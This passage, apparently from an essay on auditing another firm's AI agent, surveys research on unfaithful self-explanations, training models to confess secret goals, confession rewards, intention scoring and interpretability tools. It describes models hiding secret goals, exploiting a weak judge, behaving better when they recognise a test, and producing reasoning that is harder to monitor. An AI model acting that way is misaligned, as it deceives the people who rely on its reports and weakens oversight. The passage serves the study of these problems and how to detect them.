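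*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour by turning them into claims about what would change it. For example, one model misstated the range of a programming function, and one claim was that renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would change how often this happened. The researchers accepted a claim if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and rejected it if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims had also seemed promising enough to test, which suggests that people shouldn't accept an explanation just because it sounds plausible.

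An agent's mention of a fact does not show that the fact affected its decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged a raised probability in 92–97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Other changes had large effects on decisions but did not appear in the explanations.

Larger models may be better at this kind of explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Young found no advantage for larger models, perhaps because finding a change that would alter a decision is a different task from volunteering what influenced it. The counterfactual study also found that prompting a model with a rationale made its explanations look more like human ones but less faithful.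 If Ada prompted her agent this way, its excuses could therefore become more convincing and less faithful even if she never told it to lie.

### Training models to confess

Developers can train a model to admit faults when someone asks. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it was false. In the other half, it gave a correct answer and confirmed it.

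They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, or sharing a user's location with an outside email address, and instructed it to keep the goal confidential. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards, its F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals it admits with the share of its admissions that are true, was 0.98. With a false admission rate of 0–1%, this implies it admitted about 96% or 97% of its secret goals. By asking further questions, they recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

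This could help Ben find out whether the system prompt tells Ada's agent to skip deliveries when flour is expensive, which a hash of the prompt can't show him. But the trained model reported its instructions whether or not it had carried them out, so an admission would show that Ada had planned to defect under some conditions, but not that she had caused this particular failure. The training also left the model just as capable of pursuing the secret goal. Opening with a multiple-choice question worked better than asking directly what the secret goal was.

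OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for confessing honestly. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a prompt, and OpenAI then asked it to list everything the answer should have done and say whether it had succeeded. A second model scored this report only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the answer. In one example, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put those numbers after its sentences without making the lengths match, then admitted in its confession that it had not complied.

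Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because that average includes cases where it had nothing to confess, the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess was higher. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the model did not realise that it had made a mistake.

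In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks a truthful report backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that satisfies a judge. The advantage of telling the truth should shrink when the judge can't check the evidence, and Ben often can't check it.

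Using these confessions between firms raises a more basic difficulty. In the laboratory experiment on confessing hidden harms, people confessed much more often when the victim could not punish them, and OpenAI's training also removes punishment. But if Ada's agent confesses to Ben, Ada may lose a customer. She can choose a model without this training, train the habit out of her model, or never pass on the confession. Ben would need to know which model she used and question it himself.

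### Judging intention from behaviour

An agent's conduct can be evidence of its aims even if it gives no reasons. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, compares the chance that an agent causes some harm with the chances that other ways of acting would have produced. A rule that specifies what to do in every situation is a policy. For a given situation, let P be the chance of harm under the agent's own policy, and let P_min and P_max be the lowest and highest chances that any permitted policy could achieve. Then

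agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Agency measures how much the agent could affect the outcome. A quotient of 0 means the agent did everything it could to avoid the harm, and a quotient of 1 means it acted exactly as if it were trying to cause the harm.

Suppose the usual courier's booking service is closed at 06:00 but another courier is available. If Ada's agent books the other courier immediately, the flour has a 5% chance of missing the 08:00 deadline. If it books nobody, the flour is certain to miss it. The agent waits until 07:30 to book the other courier, and by then the flour has an 80% chance of missing the deadline.

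| Time | P_min | P_max | P | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 07:30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

At 07:30, the agent does the best it can, but by then it can't do much. Cano Córdoba weights each quotient by the agent's agency at the time, which gives (0.95 × 0.79 + 0.20 × 0) / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 0.65, compared with 0.39 for an unweighted average. The weighting therefore gives an agent that could have prevented harm early on little credit for a late effort.

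In the thesis's main example, a verdict requires an average agency of at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counts as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. Ada's agent has an average agency of 0.575, which meets the requirement, but its quotient falls between the two limits. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that these limits are arbitrary and suggests that the parties agree on them in advance.

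When the result is unclear, the method uses variations on the same events. Cano Córdoba simulated a car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocked the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, because at most moments the driver could do little to change the outcome. The program therefore varied how slippery the road was, how readily the pedestrian stepped out, and whether the truck was there. The next table shows the results for three driving programs.

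| Driving program | Versions of the events examined | Agency | Intention quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Not intentional |

The verdicts match how Cano Córdoba designed the programs, although the thesis didn't test whether people would judge them the same way. The verdict on the reckless driver stayed in the middle however many variations the program examined, so an undecided result may indicate carelessness.

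Ben could vary the price of flour. If Ada's agent books the second courier at once when flour is cheap but waits until 07:30 when it is expensive, he has good evidence of a motive. He would have to keep the two sets of results separate, because equal numbers of 0.79 and 0 quotients average about 0.4, which looks like carelessness.

To run such tests, Ben needs an accurate model of the delivery business and a copy of the agent. He can't calculate a language model's policy directly, but he can estimate it by running the copy many times. With 100 simulated mornings, his estimate of the chance of a missed delivery would usually be within ten percentage points of the true figure. He and Ada also have to agree on which policies to compare. If Ben counts keeping a loaded van outside the bakery every night as a reasonable policy, P_min falls and even a careful agent looks worse.

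The method can't detect mistaken beliefs. Cano Córdoba's thesis describes a car that reads 30 on speed signs as 80. The car would seem to be speeding on purpose, and Cano Córdoba argues that such a systematic fault is equivalent to intentional speeding for other road users. The difference still matters to Ben. If Ada's agent has misread an eight o'clock deadline as eight in the evening, she can correct it before the next delivery, but a correction won't help if she wants the deliveries to fail.

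Ada could defeat the test by handing over a better-behaved copy of her agent. The signed report of the model and prompt would make this harder, but it comes from her own computer. The agent might also behave better if it recognises that the mornings are simulated.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Tools that examine a model's internal activity might reveal whether it has recognised a test. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one stage of the calculation to the next. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the description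 has to preserve information about the activation.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated, although it had not written this anywhere. Other methods supported the finding. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

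However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description could help the second model reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Ben would therefore want to check a suspicious description another way, such as by changing the price of flour and watching what the agent does.

Another approach is to read out the individual concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for doing this. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps the model used in its reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. They present this as early work.

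Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As written reasoning becomes less informative, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and use tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

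If Anthropic still has to improve and test these tools on models it built, Ben should be cautious about relying on them for Ada's. He would also depend on others for the data. If Ada rents a model over the internet, its activations stay on the developer's computers, so even she can't see them. If she uses an open model, Ben can download the same one, give it the same input and examine the activations himself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their tool for popular open models. Ben would need the full text the agent read that morning, which he could check against the hashes in the log to make sure Ada hadn't changed it. Even then, Ada could be using a secretly modified version of the model.

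### Asking another firm's agent for an account

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, argue that developers should build agents that can give accounts of their actions to other agents and demand accounts in return. An agent would first report what it did. The other party would ask why it acted as it did and what it would have done if the facts, rules or plans had been different. The questioner would then reach a judgment and choose a remedy, such as compensation or a change of procedure.

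The agent would have to prepare for this while it worked. Cranefield and Oren want it to record, at each decision, the relevant facts, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. A log of tool calls records less. Ada's log shows that her agent didn't contact a second courier at 06:01, but not whether it considered doing so.

In their fictional example, robots deliver supplies after an earthquake. One arrives hours late because of an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey, and it answers that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old. The map was two hours old, so the operator reduces the limit to one hour. To get more frequent surveys, the operator also postpones maintenance on the mapping drones. Several of them break down a few days later, and the operator has to account for this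 to a supervisor.

The robot's answer is useful because the operator can act on it and see whether the same failure happens again. Ben could use an explanation from Ada's agent in the same way, without proving it true. If the agent says it must wait two hours before booking a second courier, he can ask Ada to reduce the wait to five minutes. If the agent still delays on mornings when flour is expensive, its explanation was false or incomplete. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the apologising models only picked a reason from a list, and models that picked the same reason later behaved differently.

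Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda and have not built such a system. They recognise that an agent could blame every failure on bad luck, so they suggest judging it by best practice. For example, a city might reasonably build drains for a once-in-20-years storm but not for a once-in-100-years one. They also note that an inquiry takes resources, so the questioner has to decide whether the failure was serious enough to justify one. A missed delivery in which Ben loses 2 units would rarely justify a full examination of Ada's agent.

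A more serious objection is that Ada will probably refuse to give Ben the access he needs. He has no authority over her agent, unlike the earthquake operator, who has authority over all the robots. He needs a working copy of the agent to test its explanations or measure its intention quotient, and he needs the model and everything it read to examine its internal activity. Those materials could reveal Ada's costs, her other customers and the lowest price she would accept. Cranefield and Oren intend their proposal for agents that belong to different organisations, and they acknowledge that an agent working for several parties may have to protect each one's privacy.

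Because honest firms also have good reasons to refuse, Ben learns little from a refusal. Suppose that 90% of firms whose agents had a real accident would refuse access, as would every firm that defected on purpose. A refusal would then lower Ben's estimate of the probability of an accident from 0.56 to about 0.53. Agreeing to the tests would be strong evidence of an accident, but only one honest firm in ten would agree.

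An independent auditor could reduce the risk to Ada by running the tests and telling Ben only the result. If Ada rents her model, its developer could examine the model's internal activity for Ben, though the developer would have to disclose information about its own customer. Either arrangement is easier to make before anything goes wrong. Ada and Ben could agree in their contract that an auditor may test her agent after, for example, three missed deliveries in a month. If Ada then refused the test, she would be breaking their agreement, and Ben could treat that as a defection without working out her agent's reasons.
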